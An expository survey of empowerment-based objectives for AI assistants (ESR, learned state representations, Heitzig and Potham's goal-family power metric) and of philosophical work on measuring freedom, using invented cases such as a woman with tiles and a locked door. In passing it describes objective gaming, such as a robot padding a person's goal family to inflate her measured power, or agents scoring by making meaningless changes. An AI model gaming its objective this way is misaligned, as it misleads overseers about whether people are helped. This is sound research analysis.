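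In a hypothetical case, a woman with a bad hip rarely leaves home because there are three steep steps outside her front door. She goes out one time in 200 when she passes the door. Even if her choice fully determines where she ends up, the mutual information is only about 0.045 bits, because a nearly constant action carries little information. Inside, she picks evenly among four chairs, which gives 2 bits. An ESR assistant would value her choice of chair more than forty times as highly as her choice of whether to go out.

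That imbalance comes from measuring effective empowerment, which counts what she does rather than what she could do. Channel capacity would give the front door a full bit. The embedding adds a second problem. On her few outings, she visited the library twice and a friend once. The matching game hardly ever includes these places, so the network may give them nearly identical vectors. If the assistant then cut off the library but not the friend's house, its estimated score might not fall.

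In the data, the effect of the steps looks like a lack of interest in the street. ESR partly addresses this because it keeps learning while it helps. If the assistant laid a ramp and she began to go out every day, the networks would learn from the new records to distinguish the library from the friend's house. But the assistant would have to lay the ramp first, and its current score gives it almost no reason to do so.

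A defender could reply that attention to behavior is an advantage. Myers and colleagues say their objective helps the person reach the states she wants, not every possible state. The woman who wants lunch never turns the tiles over, so her tiles carry no information and the assistant has no reason to bring her more. This improves on counting every arrangement. But the method discounts the street for the same reason, and nothing in the record shows that she is indifferent to the tiles but would love to go to the library.

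### Learning from an agent that tries everything

In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) make a related criticism of successor representations. These representations depend on the behavior that produced the data, and the method doesn't specify what that behavior should be. The paper proposes letting an agent gather its own data by seeking as much control as possible.

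The agent learns a collection of skills, which are ways of behaving, each labeled by a code $z$. It starts in a state $s_0$, follows a skill, and arrives at $s^+$. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from these two states which skill the agent followed. If its predictions are accurate, the skills reliably lead to different states, so the agent has a lot of control. Maximizing this control favors extreme skills over blends of other skills, so the data covers a wide range of outcomes.

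The discriminator uses two representations of a state, both of which keep only what helps to identify the skill. The forward representation $\phi(s_0)$ summarizes the starting state and groups states by what the agent can do from them. Two spots in a maze that differ only in wall color share a forward representation. The backward representation $\psi(s^+)$ summarizes the ending state and groups states by how the agent reaches them.

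Bastankhah and colleagues prove that these representations can ignore things that have nothing to do with control. They divide a state into three parts: $y$, which the agent's actions affect; $w$, which they don't affect but which influences $y$; and $e$, which they don't affect and which doesn't influence $y$. In a kitchen, $y$ might be the temperature of a pan, $w$ whether the power is on, and $e$ the pattern of sunlight on the wall. The dynamics then split as

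$$p(s' \mid s, a) = p(y' \mid y, w, a)\; p(w' \mid w)\; p(e' \mid e).$$

The proof has two steps. First, the later sunlight carries no information about which skill the agent followed, so it can't add to the mutual information. Second, reacting to the sunlight doesn't let the agent reach any new distribution of pan temperatures, because some skill that ignores the sunlight produces the same distribution. So at least one set of skills that maximizes empowerment ignores $e$.

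Other sets may be equally good and still react to $e$. To rule these out, the researchers assume that the agent chooses, among behaviors with the same results, the one whose actions depend least on the state. They also assume that the agent observes everything, that the discriminator performs as well as possible and keeps no unnecessary information, and that every value of $e$ can eventually follow every other. Under these conditions, both representations ignore $e$.

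A useful representation must also keep the features that are relevant to control, since one that ignored everything would ignore noise too. In general, even the two representations together can miss some of these features. But suppose that the relevant part of the world, $y$ and $w$, is deterministic and that any two of its states can be reached from some common start in exactly $n$ steps. If the agent maximizes its control over the state $n$ steps ahead, the backward representation gives each of these states a different description.

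### Tests under noise

The experiments used a point moving through a maze, a simulated four-legged "ant," and a kitchen that the agent saw as pixels. The researchers added random numbers to the first two and a patch of random pixels to the kitchen. This noise changed over time, but the agent couldn't influence it, and it didn't affect anything else.

In all three environments, changing a relevant part of the state moved the learned representation roughly a thousand times or more as much as changing the noise did. The researchers then froze the representations and trained new agents to earn ordinary rewards. Agents given the learned representation did substantially better than those given the raw, noisy state. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the point's coordinates from the representation almost perfectly, so the network had kept the useful information when it filtered out the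 noise.

The results were also more robust than the theory requires. A representation trained on one kind of noise still ignored other kinds. Much larger networks ignored the noise too, even though the researchers never explicitly trained them to discard information.

This is good evidence that training can remove distractions nobody could list in advance. However, none of the distractions in these tests were things the agent could control, which are the kind that cause trouble for an empowerment-maximizing assistant.

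### What a person may lose

Controllable features remain in the representation whether or not anyone cares about them. The invented room with five tiles is deterministic, so if the woman has time to set every tile, the result about backward representations applies and each of the 32 arrangements gets a different description. This guarantee makes the method attractive for a general-purpose agent, but it also ensures that the assistant will bring tiles to a person who wants lunch.

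The representation drops things that a person cares about but can't affect. Suppose a woman in bed can't reach the thermostat. If the cold stiffened her hands, the temperature would influence what she could do and would stay in the representation as part of $w$. If it only made her miserable, it would belong to $e$, which the representation drops. The assistant could then let the room get cold without lowering its score.

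In the paper's example of a door, the backward representation loses a less obvious distinction. An agent stands at the same spot beside a door that is either open or locked, and chance decides which. The same actions lead to both situations with the same probabilities, so seeing one or the other gives no information about which skill the agent followed, and the backward representation merges them. The forward representation keeps them apart because the agent can do much more from the open door.

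An assistant that scores the person's current situation would still have a reason to open the door, since more futures are available on the other side. The merging matters when the state of the door is itself the outcome. Suppose a woman needs the front door unlocked this evening so that a nurse can come in, but she can't reach the lock. Being at home has the same backward representation whether the door is locked or unlocked, because nothing she does affects which one occurs. The difference matters a great deal to her, and the assistant could easily turn the key.

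Bastankhah and colleagues recommend describing goals with backward representations, arguing that two goals reached by the same behavior are equivalent for training that behavior. That is reasonable for an agent that must reach its goals alone. But an assistant is there partly to do what the person cannot, so the differences it most needs to represent include those that only the assistant can make.

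Using a single representation for both purposes, as existing methods often do, would not solve the problem. In a small test example, two states had the same future but different pasts. Forcing the backward representation to merge them as well reduced the measured empowerment at the starting state from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero.

A representation learned from records of what a person ordinarily does can miss options she doesn't use but would value. One learned from an agent that tries everything preserves all her options, including trivial ones such as the arrangement of every tile. The designer's choice of data therefore influences what the assistant will protect, even if the designer specifies no variables by hand.

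### Text as a state

Web pages and documents also raise the question of which states count as the same, because people can describe one situation in many different words. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts ESR's estimator to text. The paper measures software agents' influence over their own futures, not a person's influence over theirs, but an assistant that worked through a browser would need a similar way to turn pages into states.

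The method uses an existing language network to convert the text of an observation into an embedding, and trains a small additional layer to compress the embedding to 32 numbers. The contrastive estimate then proceeds much as in ESR. For web pages, the input is a simplified text version that lists the elements an agent can interact with, so some selection takes place before learning begins.

To test whether the embedding matches different descriptions of the same state, Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations in two games, a grid with movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi disk puzzle. "The agent is at (2, 3)" might become "the agent sits comfortably at location (2, 3)." A direct count that treated every wording as a separate state had a typical error of 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 in the puzzle. Their method's errors were 0.048 and 0.127, slightly lower than its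 errors on text in a fixed format.

The direct count failed when the wording varied, with its average in the grid falling from 0.134 bits to 0.011. If nearly every starting description is unique, the record contains only one action from each, and an action that never varies carries no information. A finer description of outcomes alone can never lower true empowerment, but splitting up the starting situations can ruin an estimate from limited data.

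The embedding's success is less clear in the puzzle. The true average there was 0.295 bits, but the method's average on reworded text was only 0.025. This gap is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, unless the two calculations weighted the states differently. The grid results are good evidence that a learned representation can ignore differences in wording, but the puzzle results are mixed.

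A test on a shopping site's administration pages shows what learning can add. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had to find a username and password on another page and then log in, and it succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated influence of typing valid login details averaged 0.365 bits, against −0.127 for invalid ones. The negative figure must be an estimation error, because an action's true average influence can't be below zero. Still, a valid and an invalid password may differ by a few characters, and the estimator learned that passwords matter from what happened after they were typed, without anyone having specified it.

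However, the initial language network was trained on other text and for other purposes. If it represents "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" almost identically, the later layers have only a small difference by which to tell them apart. If it discards the difference completely, the later layers cannot recover it, by the data-processing inequality. An assistant would then inherit a judgment about similarity from people who may never have considered its users.

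Ellis and colleagues avoid embeddings in their coding assistant by keeping the program text itself as the state, but training data still determine which choices count. Their argument starts from a bound:

$$I(\text{next token}; \text{future text} \mid \text{text so far}) \le H(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

If a language model can easily predict the next token (a short piece of text), writing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it for her. But an unpredictable token can also be unimportant. Measured by uncertainty, choosing among sixteen equally likely names for a variable (4 bits) is a bigger decision than choosing between two equally likely algorithms (1 bit).

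The researchers also had to decide how uncertain a choice must be before it is worth leaving to the programmer. They set the probability threshold at about 80% with simulated programmers, then lowered it to 6.25% for the study with real programmers, a setting that people in a pilot study had tended to prefer. The higher threshold leaves many more small choices to the programmer. So even with a learned model of predictability, the researchers had to set by hand how large a choice must be before it belongs to the person.

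### Choosing the variables again

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026), the most ambitious recent work on training agents to seek empowerment, also returns to choosing variables by hand. Its authors include Vivek Myers, Sergey Levine and Benjamin Eysenbach, who worked on ESR. The paper trains an agent to increase its own empowerment in large environments. As in the work of Bastankhah and colleagues, the agent learns skills, and a network infers each skill from its results. Another policy then moves the agent to places where the results of its skills are easiest to tell apart.

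The agent can use everything it observes to decide how to act. But the network that identifies skills receives only certain variables, so only those count as outcomes. The researchers say they limit the network's input because an agent could otherwise get a high score by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless.

| Environment | Variables that count | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
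| Crafter, a survival and building game | 12 inventory items, out of 1,345 observed numbers | Gather materials, make tools, build shelters |
| Ant in an arena with a ball | All 42 numbers, including its joints | Go to the center of the arena |
| The same ant and arena | The ball's position only | Go to the ball and kick it in different directions |
| Robot gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions | Stay near the blocks and knock them about |

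The two ant experiments use the same body and arena, though different starting positions, so they come close to a direct test of how much the representation matters. When the representation includes all 42 numbers, the agent prefers the open center. When it includes only the ball, the agent seeks the ball. The principle of maximizing empowerment doesn't favor either representation.

Choosing the variables doesn't settle how large a difference must be to count. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, explains why this matters in continuous settings, where empowerment can grow without limit while usefulness does not. In the ant and block experiments, the researchers therefore add random noise to the states given to the skill-identifying network during training. The network can't rely on differences smaller than the noise, so the amount of noise sets how far something must move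 to count as having moved. Even with the noise, one version of the method failed when all 42 of the ant's state variables counted. The skills produced tiny differences that the network learned to recognize, which raised the score without any meaningful behavior.

With the selected variables, the agent reached seven or eight of the 22 achievements in the game Crafter per run without receiving any reward for them. The best earlier method for exploring without rewards had reached about 5.5 after the same amount of training. But many of the achievements involve collecting or making things, so counting only the inventory pointed the agent toward them.

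Ji and colleagues deliberately left health, hunger and thirst out of the list. An agent with full control over its health would be able to lower it, and they did not want to reward that skill. This reasoning makes sense for a game character, but an assistant that used the same list for a person would protect her health only to the extent that illness or death reduced what she could collect and make.

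## The case for counting goals instead of states

A list of variables, such as the inventory that counts as the outcome in Crafter, doesn't specify what a person might want, so whoever writes the list has to guess which variables her goals depend on. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose putting goals directly into the calculation by defining a person's power as her capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They take inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen's "capability approach," which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

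Their main objection to channel capacity is that it has no clear interpretation in terms of goals. A score of 5 bits might mean that a person can choose among 32 careers, or that she can arrange five tiles. They also object that channel capacity doesn't account for mistakes. It measures what a person could bring about by using the available actions perfectly, but real people sometimes press the wrong button.

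### Goals as sets of states

In this approach, a goal is a statement about the world, such as "the kitchen is clean." Mathematically, it is the set of all states in which the statement is true. The last few specks of dust in a clean kitchen can be anywhere, and all those states attain the goal equally. So a goal groups states, as $f$ does. But $f$ puts each situation into exactly one group, while goals can overlap, because the kitchen can be clean and lunch ready at the same time.

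The assistant works with a goal family, the set of goals a person might have, and a model of how she would behave if she held each one. For every goal in the family, it estimates how likely she would be to attain that goal if she tried. It is goal-agnostic in that it never tries to infer which goal she actually has. Heitzig and Potham prefer this because people's goals change, the same behavior can fit several goals, and predictions about goals are always uncertain.

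They place one condition on the family of goals, called coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. Some goal is then always attained, which keeps a person's power from falling below zero. They rightly describe coverage as a very weak form of goal-agnosticism, since a family with the single goal "anything at all" satisfies it. Coverage doesn't require the goals to depend on any particular difference between states. For example, a family with one goal for each place a person could be satisfies it, because she is always somewhere, but none of those goals depends on how her tiles are arranged.

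### From capability to power

Capability is the probability that the person would attain a goal, discounted for delay. Write $C_g(s)$ for her capability to attain goal $g$ from situation $s$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. Then

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ attains } g, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ does not attain } g \text{ and nothing more can happen}, \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

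The last line averages over the next situation $s'$, given that she pursues $g$ and that the assistant and everyone else act as the model predicts. Suppose lunch is two steps away, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the first step is through a door that opens with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays shut permanently. Her capability is 0.9 from the far side of the door and $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 0.9) \approx 0.65$ from the near side.

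Six axioms about capability narrow the recursion to this general form but leave two of its functions unspecified. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest workable functions and say they chose them for pragmatic reasons.

A person's individual power then combines her capabilities over the whole family:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

If she can choose among $k$ goals and is sure to attain whichever she picks, her power is $\log_2 k$. Seven further axioms lead to this formula, and three of them bear directly on what the assistant protects. Neutrality requires power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Unreachable-goal invariance requires that adding a goal she cannot attain does not change her power, so an author can list a trip to Mars without distorting the score. Reliability preference requires power to rise when capability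 moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which forces $\zeta$ above 1.

A small invented case shows the effect. A woman is in her living room, and the goal family contains being there, having lunch in the kitchen and sitting in the garden. Set $\zeta = 2$ and ignore delay. She already attains the first goal, which contributes 1 to the sum. If her capability is 0.6 for lunch and 0.4 for the garden, her power is

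$$\log_2(1 + 0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = \log_2 1.52 \approx 0.60 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose the assistant can make the way to the kitchen more reliable by partly blocking the way to the garden, which changes the two capabilities to 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the garden. The sum becomes 1.82 and her power rises to about 0.86 bits, so the assistant does it. This helps her if she wants lunch, but if she wants to sit in the garden, her chance has dropped from 40% to 10%. With $\zeta = 1$, the assistant would have been indifferent.

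The case for preferring reliability is easier to see in an example from the first version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. One person chooses between two certain outcomes. Another chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, so she can give any of four outcomes a probability of one half. Both have 1 bit of empowerment. With $\zeta = 2$, the first person's power is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit and the second's is $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$. It seems right that the first person has more power, because she can be certain of getting the outcome she chooses.

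The parameter $\zeta$ determines how much more. Heitzig and Potham favor $\zeta = 2$ mainly for its symmetry. If a person fully controls which of $k$ goals comes about, her power is $\log_2 k$. If pure chance picks the goal, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is the negative of the full-control value only when $\zeta = 2$. Power can be negative here because the example sets coverage aside. The symmetry argument is elegant, but it is not based on how people feel about risk.

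### How the two counts compare

Under some conditions a person's power is at least as large as her empowerment. She makes a single choice, each final outcome is a goal of its own, $\zeta = 1$, and she always takes the action most likely to attain her goal. Her capability for outcome $s'$ is then $\max_a p(s' \mid a)$. Let $Z$ be the sum of these capabilities, so that her power is $\log_2 Z$, and let $q(s') = \max_a p(s' \mid a)/Z$, which is a probability distribution. For every way of choosing actions,

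$$I(A;S') \;\le\; \sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')} \;\le\; \log_2 Z.$$

The first inequality holds because the middle expression equals the mutual information when $q(s')$ is the true overall probability of $s'$, and is larger for any other distribution. The second inequality holds because $p(s' \mid a)$ is never greater than $Z\,q(s')$. For the lamp whose switch works nine times in ten, empowerment is about 0.53 bits, while power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.85$ bits.

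For larger $\zeta$, Heitzig and Potham prove only that power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)}\big[\,I(A;S') - (\zeta - 1)\,H(S' \mid A)\,\big],$$

which subtracts a penalty for outcomes that remain uncertain after she has acted. That is how the two coin tosses can have 1 bit of empowerment and 0 bits of power. If she makes mistakes, even this guarantee fails. They conjecture that similar inequalities hold over many steps, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since connected the two measures over many steps by way of a third quantity.

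If the goals are exactly the groups of states that some $f$ treats as the same, both measures equal the logarithm of the number of groups the person can reach, provided that every action has one certain result, she makes no mistakes, and delay doesn't matter. Counting states under $f$ is therefore a special case of counting goals. The goal approach differs when the family of goals isn't a complete set of such groups.

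The choice between unlocking the door and handing over the five tiles shows how much can change.

| Goal family | Unlock the door | Hand over the tiles | The assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 places | 2 bits | 0 bits | Door |
| The 4 places and 1 pattern | 2 bits | 1 bit | Door |
| The 4 places and 4 patterns | 2 bits | 2.3 bits | Tiles |
| The 4 places and all 32 patterns | 2 bits | 5.0 bits | Tiles |

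A sixth tile now adds nothing unless the family of goals includes one that needs six tiles. This is an improvement because trivial variety no longer raises the score automatically. Under either of the first two families, the assistant unlocks the door for a woman who wants lunch, even though the second leaves some room for people who make mosaics.

But neutrality makes each pattern count as much as each place. Suppose the mosaic designer already has her tiles, the family of goals includes only the one pattern she has been waiting to try, and throwing the tiles away would open up one more place for her to go. The assistant would be indifferent between keeping the tiles and throwing them away, and if throwing them away opened up two places, it would throw them away. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham consider giving more plausible goals a larger weight in the sum. That could protect the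 pattern, but someone would have to set the weights.

### Allowing for mistakes

Basing power on a model of behavior lets the assistant take human error into account. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a menu. The assistant chooses how many options $k$ to offer, each of which attains a different goal. The person picks the one she wants with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

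where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Her power is $\log_2(k\,p_k^{\zeta})$, which is greatest at

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

An assistant maximizing empowerment would offer as many options as it could. This one stops before the menu becomes overwhelming.

The formula still allows a long menu. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best length is 19 options, from which the person picks the right one only 53% of the time. With 5 options she would be right 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. The short menu is useless to anyone who wants one of the other 14 things, but the same argument would favor ever longer menus. If $\zeta$ were 1, the sum $k\,p_k$ would keep growing with $k$ however error-prone she was. The limit on menu length therefore depends on how strongly the designer prefers reliable options to numerous ones, as well as on human error.

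Mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person orders one of two tasks and names the wrong one 10% of the time, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the assistant obeys at once, her capability to get the task she wants is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm and starts again whenever her answers disagree, her capability rises to about 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the extra delay outweighs the extra accuracy.

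The approach can produce something like obedience from an assistant that does not know what a person wants. In an example from the 2025 version, a robot can do task A or task B. If it just does A, the person gets one fixed outcome and has 0 bits of power. If it offers two buttons and commits to what each one does, she can have either task, which gives her up to 1 bit. If it responds to the buttons but leaves them unlabeled, she can only press one at random, and with $\zeta = 2$ her power falls to $-1$ bit. The robot therefore has a reason to label the buttons and do what the labels say.

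Counting goals would help the woman in bed who can't reach her thermostat. If the goal family includes both a warm room and a cool one, an assistant can raise her power by promising to set the heating as she asks, without first working out whether she is cold.

### A key and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world. A simulated person wants to reach a green square behind a locked door that she cannot open. A robot can pick up a key and unlock the door. It doesn't know about the green square, and its goal family contains one goal for every open cell.

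The robot first learned, for each cell, how the person would act if she were heading there. It then learned its own behavior from a reward based only on her power over all those cells, with $\zeta = 2$ and discount factors of 0.99. In each of five training runs with different random seeds, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

The result shows that the measure can be learned and can lead to a sensible sequence of steps. Heitzig and Potham present it as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that counting goals works better than counting states. With one goal per cell, the family of goals is the same as a record of the person's location, so an assistant that counted the locations she could reach would have had the same reason to open the door. The experiment doesn't test such an assistant. The person's goal is also on the list, and a harder test would have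 given her one that wasn't, such as keeping the door locked.

### Who writes the goal family

An explicit goal family has a clear advantage over an embedding because people can read it. If the list contains 32 tile patterns and no visit to the library, a reviewer can notice the omission before the assistant does any harm. The reviewer could not easily see a similar problem in a network that gives the library and a friend's house nearly identical vectors.

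Counting goals still requires someone to list them. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from language models, which already represent many situations and many things that people want. Training these models requires general statistical data on human goals, so the assistant would need no data about a particular person's possible goals. Heitzig and Potham expect this to reduce the risk of relying on a wrong model of what that person wants.

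That is plausible for the woman who wants lunch, since any reasonable list would include eating. It is less plausible for the mosaic designer, because general data on human goals reflect what people commonly want and write about, and an unusual goal can easily be missing. A missing goal adds nothing to the sum, so the assistant has no more reason to protect it than if $f$ had left it out.

Counting goals is also in some tension with Heitzig and Potham's wish to rely on the structure of the world instead of on meaning. They fault a rival approach, based on people's freedoms, for needing a list of "fundamental capabilities", which is hard to compile. But a goal family is much the same kind of list. Deciding whether "lunch is ready" belongs on the list, or which states make it true, requires a good deal of semantic understanding.

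The formula does not determine which family of goals to use. Each goal adds a term that is zero or positive, so adding goals never lowers the score, just as making $f$ finer never does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing capability can game the choice of its goal family. It could, for instance, raise a person's measured power by adding goals she is already certain to attain, without changing anything in her life.

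The list also affects how the assistant treats different people. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people with a formula that gives priority to those who have least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0,$$

where $I_h(s)$ is the power of person $h$ and a larger $\xi$ means a stronger priority. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. This is a strong protection for someone with only two options left. But the goal family determines who that is. A person whose two remaining options are both missing from the list has no bit for the rule to protect, while a person with two trivial options that happen to be listed has one.

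One could also revise the family of goals based on what a person does. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a middle way between their approach and assistance games.

### Making every state a goal

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a hand-chosen family of goals can distort the result, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals are much broader than others and some come in many more variations. So they consider making every state in the assistant's world model a goal of its own, which avoids the need for a separate list and automatically ensures coverage.

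The calculation also becomes easier. Suppose first that the possible futures form a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. Suppose too that a person heading for a distant state first heads for the next state on the way. Then

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta}\sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\; 2^{I(s')},$$

where $\Pr(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that she gets to $s'$ next if she tries to. The 1 stands for the current state, which she has already attained, and each remaining term covers everything beyond one possible next state. The assistant can work backward from the end without going through the goals one by one.

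Most worlds are not trees, because different paths can lead to the same state. Heitzig and Potham say the same formula still applies if each goal is a particular course of events starting from the current state. But this counts different routes to the same state as separate goals. Suppose a person has a single tile and can leave it or turn it over at each of three steps. The tile has only two states, light and dark, but with no discounting and no mistakes, the formula gives $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ goals, or about 3.9 bits. An assistant using this formula would have a reason to open a second door to a room the person can already enter.

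In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had argued against using single states as goals. They thought such goals were too specific for complex environments, and they pointed out that using them would cause problems if someone refined the world model. If the model begins to record the position of every dust particle, each position creates new goals that nobody has. The appendix removes the need to choose goals, but its results then depend on how detailed the model is.

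The level of detail matters even with a hand-written list, because a goal is a set of the model's states and can only depend on details the model includes. If the model leaves out the tiles, no set of its states means "the sun pattern is finished," so the designer's goal can't go on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give examples that depend on time. Eating an apple *after* finishing the coffee and never entering a certain room can be written as sets of states only if the state records what happened earlier. Whoever writes the list needs a more detailed $f$ before they can include such goals.

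Heitzig and Potham recognize this weakness. When they call for independent attempts to break their approach, they warn that either the choice of possible goals or the level of detail in the world model could lead to a convenient but inaccurate picture of what people can do.

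## The case that options cannot be counted without values

Philosophers and economists faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to measure how free a person is. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at traffic lights every day, and only a minority worshipped in public, so traffic rules in London probably blocked more acts than a ban on public worship would. If freedom depends on how few acts the state blocks, Albania was the freer country.

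Taylor thought this conclusion absurd and blamed the counting. A ban on worship is serious because religion is central to many people's lives, while a minute at a red light makes hardly anyone's life worse. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, an essay on libertarianism.org, replies that we can still compare amounts of freedom roughly, just as we can see that one object is bigger than another without measuring them. But we usually agree on what size means for objects, whereas to compare freedom we would first have to decide whether the ban on religion is one restriction or millions, one for every prayer, sermon and wedding it prevents.

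### Three axioms and a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked what rules a comparison of freedom should obey. They start with a finite list of options. A person's opportunity set contains the options open to her, from which she can choose one. They propose three axioms:

- **No choice, no difference.** Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves her anything to choose.
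- **Monotonicity.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these harmless-sounding axioms imply that a choice between a blue car and a red car offers exactly as much freedom as a choice between a blue car and a train. Suppose one person can travel only by red car and another only by train. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each of them also gets a blue car, they are still equally free by independence.

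The same reasoning works for sets of any size. Suppose all sets of $n$ options offer equal freedom, and take two sets of $n+1$ options. If they share an option, remove it. The remaining sets are equal by assumption, and by independence they remain equal when we put the option back. If they share no options, make a third set by replacing one option in the first set with one from the second. This third set shares an option with each of the others, so it is equal to both, and they are equal to each other.

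Sets of different sizes can't be equal. By monotonicity, two options beat one of them alone, and by independence they still do after we add the same further options to both sides. Every extra option therefore increases freedom. Writing $A \succsim B$ for "$A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$" and $|A|$ for the number of options in $A$, the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|.$$

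Empowerment in a deterministic world also ranks sets of options by size. Pattanaik and Xu called this way of judging freedom naive, and Cote (2021) reports in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that they offered the theorem as a kind of impossibility result. The independence axiom causes the problem with the cars because it ignores how much a new option adds to the ones a person already has. A blue car gives someone who has only a train a new way to travel, but it adds almost nothing for someone who already has a red car.

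The theorem also leaves open which options to list. As Cote points out, we could list every sentence a person might say, or only the option of criticizing the government. If the police let her talk about anything except politics, she loses a small share of the options on the first list and the only option on the second.

### Similar options and weighted attributes

In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu repaired the rule by adding a similarity relation, which classifies every pair of options as similar or not. The revised rule sorts a person's options into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another, then ranks sets of options by the number of groups. A car and a train make two groups, so they rank above two cars, which make one.

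The similarity relation comes from outside the theory. Suppose trains leave at 8:00, 8:20, 8:40 and 9:00. If trains are similar when they leave within ten minutes of each other, there are four groups. A limit of twenty minutes gives two groups, and a limit of an hour gives one. The one-hour limit seems right for someone taking a day trip but wrong for someone who will lose her job if she arrives twenty minutes late.

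A yes-or-no relation is also crude, because it treats all dissimilar pairs as equally dissimilar. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allow for degrees. They describe each option by its attributes, give each attribute a weight, and add up the weights of all the attributes that at least one option in the set possesses:

$$D(A) = \sum_{F \text{ found in } A} \lambda_F,$$

where $\lambda_F$ is the weight of attribute $F$. An attribute counts once, however many options share it, so a second car adds only what the first one lacked.

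The table applies two invented sets of weights to the cars and the train. To keep it simple, the train is blue too.

| Weights | Blue car and red car | Blue car and blue train |
|---|---|---|
| Each type of vehicle 4, each color 1 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| Each type of vehicle 1, each color 5 | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |

Most travelers would choose something like the first row. A film director who needs vehicles of two colors for a scene would choose the second. Simple counting is a special case of this formula, in which each option has one attribute of its own with a weight of 1 and shared attributes have a weight of 0. Someone who counts options has therefore also chosen weights, perhaps without noticing.

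Nehring and Puppe were thinking partly of biodiversity, and biologists may have objective reasons to prefer one classification of species to another. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett, 2015) argues that there are no comparable reasons to prefer one classification of human actions to another. Most people would agree that someone who can become a baseball pitcher or a poet has a wider range of careers than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop (another baseball position). We sort careers this way because we care about what people do all day. If we sorted them by first letter instead, the pitcher and the poet would belong together.

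Garnett also identifies a limit to this argument. People can agree about how varied some options are and still disagree bitterly about their worth. For instance, two people may both think a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than one between a contraceptive and an abortion, even if one of them thinks abortion is gravely wrong. Judging variety does involve values, but people on both sides of a moral dispute often share those values.

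Cote suggests a way to avoid even these judgments. We could call two options more dissimilar the more likely a given person is to have a preference between them. A survey could then supply the similarities, and nobody would have to declare any option good. But the similarities would reflect the population surveyed. Most diners don't care whether their beef is kosher, so the measure would treat kosher and non-kosher beef as nearly the same option, even though the difference may determine whether an observant Jew can eat dinner.

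### Options worth having

Another problem with measures that reward variety is that they would presumably give a good deal of credit to the option of being beheaded at dawn, since it is very different from anything else a person might do tomorrow. Amartya Sen, whose work inspired Heitzig and Potham, used this example to argue that some options add nothing to a person's freedom. He also argued that a buyer choosing among several cars gains no freedom when the dealer offers a copy of one of them with a defective gearbox. Sen concluded that how much freedom a set of options offers depends on how the person values them, and Garnett quotes him as finding it "absurd to dissociate" the two.

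The examples are convincing, but they are hard to turn into a rule. If an option counted only when a person currently preferred it to all her other options, a government could ban cars, buses and bicycles without reducing the freedom of someone who likes trains best. That can't be right, and Sen himself held that freedom also includes the process of choosing without interference.

In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed a looser test, which counts a new option if some rational person could prefer it to all the others available. This test counts the bus and the bicycle but excludes the beheading and the broken gearbox. Garnett lists other writers who appeal to preferences the person might come to have, to those of a typical person, to values that people with different outlooks could all accept, or to what is objectively valuable. Each version requires someone to decide which preferences are rational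 or typical, or which values are correct.

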